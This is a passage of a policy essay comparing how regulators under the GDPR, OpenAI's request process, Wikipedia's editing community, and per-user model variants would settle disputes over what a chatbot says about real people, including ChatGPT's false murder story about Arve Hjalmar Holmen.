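Even if the weights contain personal data, the operator may not have to change them. In its January 2026 guidance, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could do against the operator's freedom to run its business. The latter depends on whether the change is feasible, how much computing power, staff and money it would require, and what environmental damage it would cause.

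CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a model correctly tells users what position a public figure holds, and the operator may refuse that person's request because of the cost of retraining. In the second, a company has trained a model on real cases to help insurers, and hasn't made it anonymous because that would have worsened its performance. A claimant who never objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions make the model reveal the financial settlement of their claim. In this case, the operator must in principle offer a solution.

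The examples differ in almost every respect, so they are easy to decide, but many cases fall between them, including Dr Berg's. Her reprimand is official and concerns her work, like the public figure's position, but disclosing it hurts her, as disclosure hurts the claimant. CNIL is clearer about false statements, since it gives wrongly attributing a crime to someone as an example of harm that counts in the requester's favour.

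Where retraining would cost too much, CNIL recommends filters, if the operator can show that they work and that users can't get round them. An operator can also handle several requests in one round of retraining, with a filter in place until then. CNIL prefers general rules that stop a system from producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because a blacklist can reveal who is on it. A general rule protects requesters better than the filter on "David Mayer" did. However, a rule that replaced names with pseudonyms would remove every surgeon's record from the answers to hide one surgeon's. CNIL suggests such rules for systems that aren't meant to produce personal data, but people use general chatbots to find out about other people.

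A more basic objection to considering cost is that the harder a company makes its model to correct, the stronger its argument for not correcting it. noyb's principle that technology must follow the law would rule out this argument, and in *Google Spain* the Court held that an operator's economic interest alone can't justify a serious intrusion on privacy. CNIL partly answers the objection by warning operators that they may later have to grant requests they can now refuse, if techniques such as unlearning improve. That gives operators some reason to follow the research, but less reason to fund it.

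### The man whom ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer was a false story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. In the story, the two boys' bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. These details made the story more dangerous because anyone who knew him slightly would have recognised him.

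Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian regulator. The complaint relied on Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. In it, noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate answers about him, to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and to impose a fine. OpenAI warned users that answers might be wrong, but noyb argued, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may not be true.

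By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web, which noyb acknowledged might make the story less likely to come up again. OpenAI had thus reduced the harm before any regulator looked at the case, though not in response to Holmen's complaint. He still had no assurance about what the model would produce when it didn't search.

The case then stalled over which regulator should handle it. When a company operates across Europe, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment normally takes the lead, and OpenAI's main establishment is in Dublin. noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway by directing the complaint at the American company and arguing that the Irish office was mainly a sales operation with no real power over the model, but by 30 June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. Some twenty months after the complaint, noyb's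 log still listed the case as pending, with no entry after 30 June 2025.

The 2024 complaint has gone no faster. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator concluded in September 2024 that the case wasn't Austria's alone to decide, and the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending nineteen months after noyb filed it. Neither complaint involves a difficult balance between privacy and the public's right to know. Holmen's ought to be about the easiest case a regulator could get, because nobody has an interest in reading that an innocent man killed his children.

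### A reform that has not passed

The EU has been trying to change the GDPR while these complaints wait. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information that could identify someone would not necessarily count. An AI company could then have argued more convincingly that its weights contained no personal data, so Articles 16 to 18 didn't apply to them.

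The member states rejected that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position they agreed in October 2026. That position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also make it easier to train AI models on sensitive data, with new safeguards. The European Parliament hasn't yet agreed its own position, and negotiations between the institutions can't start until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, which noyb analysed in *Ranking*. In early December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the talks in Parliament had paused because its largest party group was split. The rights to correction, erasure and restriction therefore remain as they were.

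### Speed, reach and cost

The obvious weakness of this view is that the legal process can be slow. The Spanish regulator decided Costeja González's complaint in less than five months, but the Court of Justice ruled more than four years after he had made it, and the case then had to go back to Spain. Regulators are also getting busier. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that the number of people contacting the Irish regulator rose by 45% in 2025 and in early 2026 was 60% above its 2024 level, largely because people were using language models to write their complaints.

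Defenders of the law can reply that regulators and courts don't need to hear most cases. Operators have to meet the GDPR's deadlines even when no regulator is involved, and the threat of review should make them take requests seriously. One judgment can also govern a great many decisions. Google has decided requests about some six million links under the test from *Google Spain*, so the four years that the case took look more reasonable when spread across all of them. Others can also learn from the relatively few erasure cases that regulators do decide. The European Data Protection Board's register contains more than 500 final decisions on erasure, more than on any other subject.

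This reply is good only once there is a leading case, and there isn't one for chatbots yet. Until the Irish regulator or a court decides whether OpenAI has to correct a model or may just filter its output, operators have to guess what the law requires, and the other complaints remain pending behind Holmen's.

Regulators can sometimes act before anyone complains. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how the regulator's staff discuss AI products with companies before the products launch in Europe and try to get risks fixed at the design stage. Building a way of handling corrections into a product costs much less than adding one later. However, companies take part voluntarily, and although these discussions can help prepare for a dispute like Dr Berg's, they cannot decide it.

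Data protection law can reach companies based outside the EU. In *Google Spain*, an American company had to obey a Spanish regulator because its subsidiary in Spain sold advertising, and noyb used the same reasoning against OpenAI. But the Court limited delisting to the EU in 2019, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice limits geographical scope of right to be forgotten* reports, and the GDPR protects only living people. A regulator also can't correct copies it doesn't know about, though operators that grant a request must tell anyone they have passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

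A requester normally pays nothing, and noyb argued Holmen's case for him, so data protection law is much more accessible than a libel suit. The operator and the public pay instead. Large companies can afford lawyers, and fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover give them a reason to hire them. A university that runs a small public model has the same duties without a comparable legal department. CNIL's proportionality test helps such operators because it takes their resources into account.

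Money and staff could shorten the delays, but they would not make the balancing test more precise. Google and CNIL both refused the four requests in *GC and Others*, and the Court then gave them a stricter test to apply. In *Google Spain*, the Commission and several governments misjudged what the law required. A surgeon can't predict her result from the text of Article 17 any better than from OpenAI's nine factors. The legal route still benefits her because regulators and judges must give reasons and a higher court can correct them in public.

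### How the law would treat Dr Berg

Dr Berg's best course is to object under Article 21 and ask for erasure on that ground. While the operator considers her objection, she can ask it to restrict processing of the sentence about 2014. If it refuses either request, she can go to her regulator and then to court.

Under *Google Spain*, her rights normally prevail in searches for her name, and she needn't prove that the finding harms her. Twelve years is a long time, which also helps her. But the public's interest is unusually strong, because she still operates and the finding concerns consent to surgery. European regulators' 2014 guidelines on the ruling say that members of regulated professions usually have a role in public life. The driver in *Hurbain* was also a doctor, but he had caused a road accident, which had no bearing on how he treated his patients. A regulator would probably let the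 chatbot keep the finding for as long as she practises, but her case would be much stronger once she retired.

She could still get more from the law than from OpenAI's form. Because the operator may present the reprimand without its date or later events, she can argue that the information is incomplete and ask for a supplementary statement under Article 16. She could also ask the regulator to follow *Google Spain* closely and keep the finding out of answers to queries that give only her name. The first request seems likely to succeed. The second might, though the public's interest in a surgeon's record counts against it, as it does against full erasure.

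The children's doctor has the simplest claim, because the board never reprimanded this Dr Berg. Article 16 requires the operator to correct a statement that it did. Under a 2022 ruling on search engines, she has to supply only the evidence she could reasonably be expected to find. A clean record from the medical register should be enough.

The former patient would probably be content with a dated finding and a note that no complaint has followed. But if the operator granted the surgeon's request in full, the patient would have no right under Articles 16 to 18 to have the finding restored, because the data is about someone else. She would have to rely on the operator or the regulator to consider the interests of people like her.

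## The case for letting a community of editors decide

Neither OpenAI's procedure nor the GDPR lets the former patient help decide what the chatbot tells people about her surgeon. On Wikipedia, which volunteers write, she could argue on an article's discussion page for keeping the 2014 finding. The surgeon could argue against keeping it there, and anyone could read both arguments years later.

Supporters of this view think the best way to settle contested knowledge is in the open, among people who follow shared rules about sources. An editor who wants to keep a sentence must show its source, and it shouldn't matter whether she can afford a lawyer. Because the rules concern sources, they also work for disputes that data protection law doesn't cover, such as which country a valley belongs to.

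Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia, thinks editors also judge sources better than courts do. He told Mullin, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, about a German court that objected to an article because its editors had relied on trade publications instead of state media or leading newspapers. Editors who know a field may have good reason to trust a specialist publication, or even a blog, over a newspaper. Rogers is not neutral, since his job includes defending Wikipedia, but someone who has read about a subject for years plausibly knows its sources better than a judge who encounters it in one case.

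### How English Wikipedia settles a dispute

In spring 2024, Wikipedia's test for a disputed statement was whether readers could check it against a reliable published source. Even an editor who is certain that something is true can't add it until a reliable source has published it. An older version of the verifiability policy put this as "verifiability, not truth". Volunteers can't work out what happened in an operating theatre in 2014, and the test doesn't require them to. When reliable sources disagree, editors report what each side says, in proportion to its prominence. They would describe both countries' claims to the valley. If newspapers had printed the surgeon's and the anaesthetist's accounts of the missing consent form, editors could describe both accounts.

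The test can be maddening for the people in the articles, because they know their own lives better than any newspaper does. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, suggests getting a journalist to write about them. They can also publish a statement on their own website, and editors may cite it if it isn't unduly self-serving and makes no claims about anyone else.

Wikipedia has stricter rules for material about living people. Its biographies of living persons policy requires editors to remove contentious material immediately, without waiting for discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. Editors can't support a claim about someone with court records or other public documents alone, and they can't cite a self-published web page about that person by anyone else. If the person isn't well known, editors should include only material relevant to why that person is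 in the encyclopedia, and take special care with anything that could damage their reputation. Once an editor has deleted material on these grounds in good faith, anyone who wants to restore it unchanged must first get the other editors' agreement.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a statement stays in ChatGPT's answers until the person it describes persuades the company to remove it. Wikipedia's rules would also block the easiest way to influence a chatbot. Editors would reject the page the surgeon paid for as self-serving and the former patient's page as self-published.

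When Wikipedia editors disagree, they should stop changing the article and discuss it on its talk page. The three-revert rule, part of Wikipedia's edit warring policy, bars an editor from undoing other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours. A first offence usually leads to a 24-hour block. The limit covers all of a person's accounts combined, and administrators will usually treat a fourth revert just after the 24 hours as edit warring too. Being right does not excuse breaking the rule, but editors may keep removing obvious vandalism and poorly sourced contentious claims about living people.

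On Wikipedia, someone who keeps restoring her own version risks losing the ability to edit at all. The same rule would remove the advantage that the last person to ask has when edits to a model conflict.

If editors don't agree on the talk page, any of them can open a request for comment, inviting the wider community into the discussion. About five to 20 people commonly take part, according to Wikipedia's requests for comment FAQ. An experienced editor who stayed out of the discussion can then close it with a written summary of the outcome. In the meantime, an administrator, a volunteer elected by other editors to hold extra powers, can protect the page by restricting who may change it. This stops the fighting, but it leaves readers with whichever version was there at the time.

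The last stage is the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that had 15 members in October 2025. It rules mainly on how editors behave. In January 2025, for example, it barred eight editors from articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict because of their conduct. If the surgeon and her former patient took their dispute to the committee, it might ban one of them for misconduct, but it wouldn't normally decide whether the 2014 finding belongs in the article, and no other body has the final say on that.

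### How edit wars end

Wikipedia keeps nearly every past version of every article, so researchers can check whether its disputes end. Outsiders have no comparable record of the decisions that Google and OpenAI make.

Detecting an edit war takes some care, because editors also undo each other's changes when they clean up vandalism. In 2007, Kittur and colleagues compared simple page measures, such as the numbers of revisions and reverts, with how often editors had tagged an article as controversial, as *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011) and a later study by some of the same researchers recount. That later study, by Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, points out that heavily disputed articles such as those on Gdansk and euthanasia had no such tag. Its own method relies on mutual reverts, where two editors have each undone the other's work:

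M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

M is the article's controversy score, and E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. For each mutual revert, Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and Nʳ is the reverting editor's number. The formula counts only the smaller of the two. A mutual revert between editors with 400 edits and three edits adds three to the sum, while one between editors with 400 and 300 adds 300. Vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits, so repairs to their damage hardly affect the score. The researchers also left out the pair who fought most, so that a feud between two people wouldn't make an article look controversial. They compared the scores with human judgments and treated anything above about 1,000 as controversial.

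In a January 2010 copy of English Wikipedia, about 12,000 of the 3.2 million articles, or roughly 0.4%, scored above 1,000 under this method, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012) reports that most articles in other languages also developed peacefully.

These figures make the community look somewhat better than it is. An article can be peaceful because its editors agree or because hardly anyone has looked at it. The researchers set aside articles with fewer than 100 edits as evidently free of conflict, and an article about an ordinary surgeon would probably have fewer. A false statement could stay in that article for years without causing a single revert.

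The controversial articles followed three patterns. In some, the score rose quickly and then levelled off as the editors reached a consensus. In a small number, peace and war alternated. Yasseri and colleagues measured this cycle in 44 articles about solid facts and found an average of about 1,300 edits between wars. In the rest, the fighting never stopped. Consensus became rarer as scores rose, and above a million the researchers found only endless wars, in which new editors kept replacing those who left.

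When the score levels off, people have stopped fighting, but they may not have persuaded each other. From reading talk pages, Yasseri and colleagues concluded that debates seldom ended on their merits. Usually an outsider intervened, people became exhausted, or one side clearly outnumbered the other. This conclusion challenges the view that shared rules about sources settle disputes, although it rests on the researchers' impressions and not on a count. They also found that in many articles, the five pairs of editors who fought most accounted for over half of the score. Readers still benefit from a stable article, however its editors arrived at it.

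The results suggest that a community editing a model would handle a dispute about a surgeon's record better than one about a border. Religion and politics cause conflict in every language edition, and one of the study's examples of a major edit war is the article on the Liancourt Rocks, islets that Korea and Japan both claim. The dispute about the valley could go the same way. A dispute about one surgeon's record would attract far fewer people and is less likely to go on forever, though it might end because the surgeon gave up.

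### Disputes that nobody closes

Requests for comment are a better test of the community's formal procedure, because editors open them when ordinary discussion has failed. *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018) is a dataset of 7,316 of these requests. They date from 2011 to 2017, according to *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, an MIT News article about the study that Im and colleagues based on the dataset. Editors formally closed about 57%. About 33% went stale, meaning that a bot removed the notice after 30 days and nobody had resolved the matter. The remaining tenth or so ended informally because the participants overwhelmingly agreed.

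The researchers also interviewed ten of the editors who closed requests most often. Some requests went stale because the person who opened them was unclear or worded the question to favour one side. Others attracted so much bickering that no volunteer wanted to read it all, or concerned subjects too obscure to interest anyone. A request about Dr Berg could easily fail for lack of interest, because the procedure needs the opinions of strangers, who would care very little about a question that matters enormously to two people.

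A third is a high failure rate, but editors had already tried and failed to settle these disputes on the talk page, so it doesn't follow that a third of all disagreements on Wikipedia go unresolved. The number of new requests has also fallen, from about three a day before 2021 to about two a day in 2024, according to the FAQ. Even if every request produced a clear result, two a day would be far fewer than the thousands of delisting requests that Google receives every week. A community could handle that many only if it settled almost all of them without a formal discussion.

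### What happens when people go over the editors' heads

Some people skip the community and write to the Wikimedia Foundation, which nearly always refuses them. In 2024, it received 664 requests to alter or remove content, excluding copyright complaints, and granted four, or 0.6%. It granted none between July 2012 and June 2014, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia has rejected all requests to remove/alter content since 2012*. Requests have increased since 2024, with 532 in the second half of 2025 alone (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

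These figures don't show that Wikipedia is much stricter than Google, which agrees to remove about half of the links that people complain about. Google's figures include easy requests as well as hard ones, because a person who wants a delisting applies to Google. On Wikipedia, volunteers deal with most complaints before the Foundation hears of them, and the Foundation doesn't count those. If Dr Berg deleted a false sentence about herself, or persuaded an editor to do it, her complaint would not be among the 664. The two organisations also grant different things, since a delisting leaves the page itself unchanged, while the Foundation would be changing the article for every reader.

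The 0.6% therefore measures how often the Wikimedia Foundation overrules its editors, and is a poor guide to how often people get articles about themselves changed. The Foundation thinks users should decide what belongs on its sites whenever the law allows it. Rogers said that in the United States the Foundation tells people who complain to go through the community and be persuasive. Very few of the requests rely on the right to erasure. The Foundation received and refused one such request for content removal in the second half of 2017, according to Techdirt's *Wikimedia's Transparency Report*. It also received one in the second half of 2025, but that request concerned user accounts.

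Rogers estimated that granting a request takes about an hour of one employee's time, while fighting one in a European court costs from about $30,000 for a single hearing to a few hundred thousand dollars. He said an organisation that cared only about money would give in. The Foundation can defer to its editors partly because of Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users write. An AI company might not have the same freedom. ChatGPT's users don't write its sentences, so OpenAI may find it harder to argue that someone else is responsible for a false one.

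Courts outside the United States can also overrule the community. On 4 August 2025, the Foundation carried out a Portuguese court's order, while pursuing an appeal, in a case brought by Caesar DePaço, the subject of a Wikipedia article. *Court order snips out part of Wikipedia article* (JPxG, Bri and Soni, 2025) reports that the Foundation had to remove four categories of content and hand over the IP and email addresses of eight editors who had added it. The rest of the article stayed up, but volunteers who write about litigious people now have to consider that a court may learn who they are. An editor with no personal stake in Dr Berg's case might reasonably decide that her article isn't worth the risk.

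### What a model would need

A community can govern Wikipedia because every article has a history, disputed facts have citations, and thousands of editors already know the rules. A model's weights have none of these. If a chatbot produces the sentence about 2014 from its weights, an editor has no earlier version to restore and no footnote to check. Even if she knew the sentence was unsupported, she would have to ask the operator to correct or remove it.

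An operator could at least publish a history of its own interventions, with an entry for each filter, edit and refusal. After the relabelling in Grokipedia's log, a community would want a log that the operator couldn't quietly rewrite, perhaps with copies held by people outside the company. The log would also have to omit personal details, or the record of the surgeon's request would publicize the finding she wanted removed.

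A chatbot that uses retrieval can provide citations more easily, because its answer comes from documents it can link to. Editors could then decide which kinds of documents it may use for claims about living people. Wikipedia's rules would have excluded Thomas Germain's hot dog page, because they forbid citing an extraordinary boast on a personal website. A rule about sources would also be far easier to review than a change to the model's weights. But a chatbot that can't use a bad web page may still repeat the same claim from what it learned in training.

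Korean Wikipedia's community has some experience governing an AI system. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied a tool called WikiVault. A volunteer editor built it with support from Wikimedia Korea and released it in spring 2025. The tool uses a language model mainly to translate articles from English, and an editor reviews the result before publishing it. Every edit made with the tool is labeled in the article's history, so other editors can find and check it.

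Only 55 editors used WikiVault in its first ten months, but they used it to produce 11.1% of the edition's new articles and 27.0% of its added text. The other volunteers couldn't review the material as quickly as it arrived, so they organised new efforts to check it and eventually limited how much people could use the tool. Song and colleagues credit this partly to the tool's legitimacy in the community and partly to the labels and limits. One coauthor belongs to Wikimedia Korea, so the team isn't entirely detached, but the community clearly noticed a problem and changed its rules.

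WikiVault lets Korean editors control what enters their encyclopedia, but not what the underlying language model has learned. It's evidence that volunteers can supervise an AI tool whose output goes on pages they already control. Governing a chatbot would be harder because most of its answers appear in private conversations that editors don't see.

The Korean case also raises the question of which community should decide. The translated articles carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to describe it. Wikipedia's language editions normally make these choices separately. Rogers gave the example of images of Muhammad, which editions handle differently. A shared model answers people in many languages from the same weights, so a single group of editors would have to agree on many questions that Wikipedia's editions have never had to settle together.

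An AI company would also have to find the editors. Many people will write an encyclopedia for a charity without pay, but they seem less likely to volunteer to handle complaints for OpenAI. Paying an independent body would solve the recruitment problem, but the editors would then have to stay independent of the company funding them.

### Too few editors

Even Wikipedia is short of editors. In July 2025, the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung published a check of more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles in the German edition. Its reporters used AI to look for suspicious claims, its archivists examined the results, and an article counted as faulty only if two human reviewers were convinced. They found problems in more than a third of the articles. At least 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained claims that had never been correct. The Signpost notes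 that the German edition has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and about four times as many articles, which makes roughly eight times as many articles per volunteer.

Many of the errors were minor, such as an old count of Levi's shops, and the newspaper had to withdraw its complaint about where a Scottish road ends. The volunteers also responded well, addressing about a quarter of the problems within two weeks. But they were working from a list that the newspaper's staff had compiled. Leonhard Dobusch, a professor of organisational science who edits Wikipedia, observed that articles improve quickly when they suddenly attract wide interest. This does little to help people like Dr Berg, who will never attract wide interest.

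Dobusch suggested paying about 50 editors to keep articles up to date, but Wikimedia Germany rejected the idea as unrealistic. It would be much more realistic for a large AI company, which already pays staff to review requests and could have some of those staff apply rules written by a community.

English Wikipedia has had trouble finding administrators, too. In the first half of 2025, only three people became administrators through the traditional selection process, fewer than in the first half of any previous year. The community responded by adding elections in which editors first discuss the candidates and then vote without debate, in the style of a secret ballot. Editors elected 11 new administrators in a 2024 trial, and 18 people ran in the second round in July 2025. The community can therefore repair its own institutions, though slowly.

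### Groups that know the rules

A small group of active editors can also gain too much power. Yasseri and colleagues observed that people who joined a talk page late had little chance of becoming central to the discussion, and that the most active participants hardly ever changed their minds. Dr Berg would arrive as a newcomer, upset and unfamiliar with the rules. The policy on living people says that editors should be kind to her, but also that being demanding, though understandable for people in her position, is often less effective. After the German newspaper published its check, some readers wrote to it that editors had rebuffed their corrections, sometimes rudely.

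A group of editors can do more damage if it stays polite and knows the policies well. In 2023, the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that a committed group of editors had distorted English Wikipedia's account of the history of Jews in Poland. The Arbitration Committee investigated, barred three editors from the topic and tightened the restrictions on sources. The committee focuses on conduct, so it is better at dealing with editors who misuse sources than with a well-behaved majority that is wrong.

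Defenders of the community can answer that its openness allowed two historians to make this case. They could read the articles' past edits and the arguments behind them, and the committee had to respond in public. If a few reviewers at an AI company consistently favoured one account of a country's history, outsiders would see only the chatbot's answers. Entrenched groups can still form in an open community, but they are much easier to expose there.

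### Waiting while the harm continues

Wikipedia's policy on living people reverses the usual order by having editors delete a poorly sourced accusation before discussing it. Someone whose patients are reading a false accusation therefore doesn't have to wait for a request for comment, which can take 30 days and still end without a result. The people who want the accusation restored have to wait instead. If a Wikipedia article had contained ChatGPT's false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons, he could have removed it himself in a minute, without waiting for a regulator.

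The shortcut doesn't help someone who objects to a true, well-sourced statement. She has to persuade other editors, and long discussions may put off the volunteers who could close them. WikiConference's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019) describes Wikum, a tool that lets several people summarise a long discussion piece by piece. Early tests with eight people who often close discussions suggested it could help, but it wouldn't help if nobody had joined the discussion.

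She also has to mention the 2014 finding on a public page to argue that people should forget it. More people may then read about it than ever before. To limit this, Wikipedia's editors can blank a discussion after it ends, and a small team can hide sensitive details from the page history. The policy also tells editors who ask about a claim not to reveal so much that they defeat the purpose of asking. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the community handles some of its most delicate disputes partly out of public view, as a company would.

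### How the community would treat Dr Berg

Wikipedia would probably have no article about Dr Berg. It doesn't have articles on people no reliable, independent source has covered. If newspapers had written about her only because of the 2014 hearing, its editors would generally avoid writing a biography of an otherwise private person based on that one event. If somebody had written one anyway and she asked for its deletion, an administrator could delete it even if editors discussed the request and reached no clear agreement.

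If a community instead applied the same rules to the chatbot's answer about the surgeon, the board's own record wouldn't be enough, because it's a public document about a living person. A newspaper report would help, but even for public figures, editors should leave out an incident they can't find in multiple reliable sources. If the only sources were the board's record and one archived newspaper article, the surgeon could probably get the sentence removed. That's a better result than she could expect under OpenAI's criteria or the GDPR.

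If several good newspapers had covered the hearing, she would probably lose. Editors shouldn't remove appropriate material simply because the person it describes objects, and the policy sets no time limit on including well-documented events. They would still have to describe the reprimand accurately, keep it in proportion to the rest of her career, and report any denial she had made. The chatbot would need a good reason to keep the finding in its second sentence.

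The children's doctor would win immediately. No source supports the claim that the board reprimanded her, so any editor could remove it without asking anyone.

The former patient could take part in the discussion, though she shouldn't edit the material herself if she has a serious dispute with the surgeon. She would have a strong objection to the rules. An encyclopedia can leave out a surgeon's disciplinary record because few people use one to choose a surgeon, but many people ask a chatbot. A community that governed a chatbot might decide that a medical board's register is a reliable source about the doctors on it, in which case the finding would stay. The patient could propose that rule and argue for it before anyone ruled on Dr Berg's request.

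## The case for giving different users different answers

People who hold the fourth view doubt that the chatbot needs to tell everyone the same thing about Dr Berg, whether a company, a court or a community of editors decides what that is. They argue that if each user, customer or country can have its own version of the chatbot, people who disagree can keep the versions they prefer, and most conflicts need no common ruling.

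The view appeals to anyone who thinks no single body should control what millions of people read. OpenAI lets users steer ChatGPT with their own instructions for a similar reason. It argues that training its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with several voices, warns that a chatbot people take to be neutral can influence them without their noticing, which risks "manufactured consensus". It suggests that a choice of personas might help, but acknowledges that researchers have barely studied whether it does.

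### How an operator can separate answers

Saved memory lets a chatbot give different users different answers. OpenAI ties each memory to one account and doesn't share it with anyone else, even a colleague in the same business workspace. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use saved memories, such as where someone lives, to word its web searches, so two people who ask the same question can get answers based on different pages.

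A document store lets a chatbot give different customers different answers. A hospital group's chatbot, for example, might search the group's own files, which other customers' chatbots can't reach. But retrieval becomes less reliable as the store grows. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) tested a simple retriever that fetched three facts at a time. The retriever found everything a question needed 62% of the time in a store of 34 facts, but 9% in a store of 1,000.

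An operator can also give each customer a small add-on module, a set of extra numbers used alongside the shared weights. This doesn't have to require much hardware. In tests reported in *Scute* (2026), a single graphics card held separate modules for 1,024 customers and handled six requests a second with acceptable delays.

Li's own method uses even less space, about 88 kilobytes for a hundred facts. The model has a lookup table triggered by particular words, and each user's facts occupy a few rows. The server writes a user's rows into the table before answering that user and restores the original rows afterwards, so the table never holds two users' facts at once. Alternatively, several sets of facts can share one table if their trigger words differ. If the words are the same, later facts overwrite earlier ones, so the surgeon and her former patient, who want different answers to the same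 question, would need separate tables. Li tested only small models, with at most 1.22 billion parameters, and they were poor at combining stored facts. For example, a model given the facts that a user's doctor was Patel and that Patel worked at Globex could seldom work out where the user's doctor worked.

Some modules activate based on the question, regardless of who asks it. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives every edit its own module, which the operator can later remove. The model turns each question into a list of numbers, compares it with a stored key for each edit, and switches on the nearest module if the match is close enough. Everyone who asks about an edited fact gets the new answer, so the operator would also need to check the user's identity to give the surgeon and the patient different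 answers.

A system can also choose the wrong module. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports a test that divided edits among five modules and used a language model to pick one for each question. The edits worked on 61.9% of reworded questions, compared with 66.3% when one module held them all.

A filter can give users in different countries different answers. The operator estimates a user's country from her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection, and applies that country's rules to the output.

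### Google v CNIL

The best precedent for giving users in different places different answers comes from search. When Google granted a delisting request, it used to remove the link from its sites for EU countries but leave it on google.com, where someone in Paris could still find it. In May 2015, CNIL ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its site worldwide. Google refused, but later offered geo-blocking, which would have hidden the links from anyone with an IP address in the requester's country, whichever version they used. CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

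Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the EU's top court to interpret the law. Google's search engine was much like a shared model, because all its versions drew their results from the same index.

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU, which had itself created delisting, held that EU law didn't require Google to remove links worldwide. Google had to remove them from its versions for all the member states, and take measures to prevent people in the EU from reaching them or at least "seriously discourage" them from doing so. The Court observed that many countries don't recognise a right to delisting, and that the balance between privacy and freedom of information varies around the world. EU legislators had struck that balance for the EU but not for other countries.

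The Court accepted that worldwide removal would fully meet the law's aim, and that a link seen outside the EU could have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it. EU law doesn't forbid worldwide removal, so the Court left national regulators and courts free to order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by their own country's standards.

CNIL tried to rely on that freedom when the case returned to France, but lost. Blocman (2020), in *Annulment of CNIL’s demand that Google apply de-referencing*, reports that the Conseil d'État annulled the fine in March 2020 because no legislation in force allowed delisting to extend beyond the EU and CNIL hadn't weighed the competing rights before punishing Google.

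The ruling supports different answers for different jurisdictions, but gives little support to a separate version for each user. The CJEU noted that the public's interest in a link could vary even between member states, but it expected their regulators to cooperate and reach one decision for the whole EU.

OpenAI allows country versions of ChatGPT to differ even less. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer must disclose what type of information is missing and why.

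OpenAI's promise covers products it offers directly to consumers, so it might not apply to a version of ChatGPT run by a partner in the United Arab Emirates. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a version in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with content restrictions. G42 is an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the UAE president's brother. A person who worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

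### Which conflicts separation can settle

Separate versions work well when users have different preferences. If one user wants short biographies and another wants every detail, both can have what they want without making anyone else worse off. They also work well when laws differ, because an operator can follow each country's rules without imposing them on other countries.

Of the four kinds of conflict, the dispute over the valley is therefore the best suited to giving different users different answers. Users in each country could see the border their own law recognises, and neither version would accuse anyone of wrongdoing. But users in a third country would still need an answer, and OpenAI's promise would rule out contradictory borders in ChatGPT. Describing both claims to everyone, as Wikipedia's editors would, would be simpler.

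Remembering which city a user lives in might help the chatbot describe the right one of the two doctors named Berg. However, the mistake is treating them as one person, and the operator should correct that for everybody.

Giving different users different answers helps the surgeon and the anaesthetist much less. A chatbot could tell each of them that the other was to blame for the missing consent form, but it would still have to give their colleagues and patients one account or both.

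Private versions can't satisfy either the surgeon or her former patient, because both requests concern what the chatbot tells other people. The surgeon already knows what happened in 2014, so she gains nothing if the chatbot stops mentioning it to her. She wants to change what it tells people who are choosing a surgeon, and the patient wants those people to know about the finding.

The problem with giving different users different answers is most serious for a person the chatbot has defamed. If OpenAI had corrected the false murder story only on Arve Hjalmar Holmen's own account, he would have seen an accurate answer while his neighbours could still read that he had killed his sons. Letting each neighbour choose a version wouldn't help him either, because he has a claim against any of them hearing the false one.

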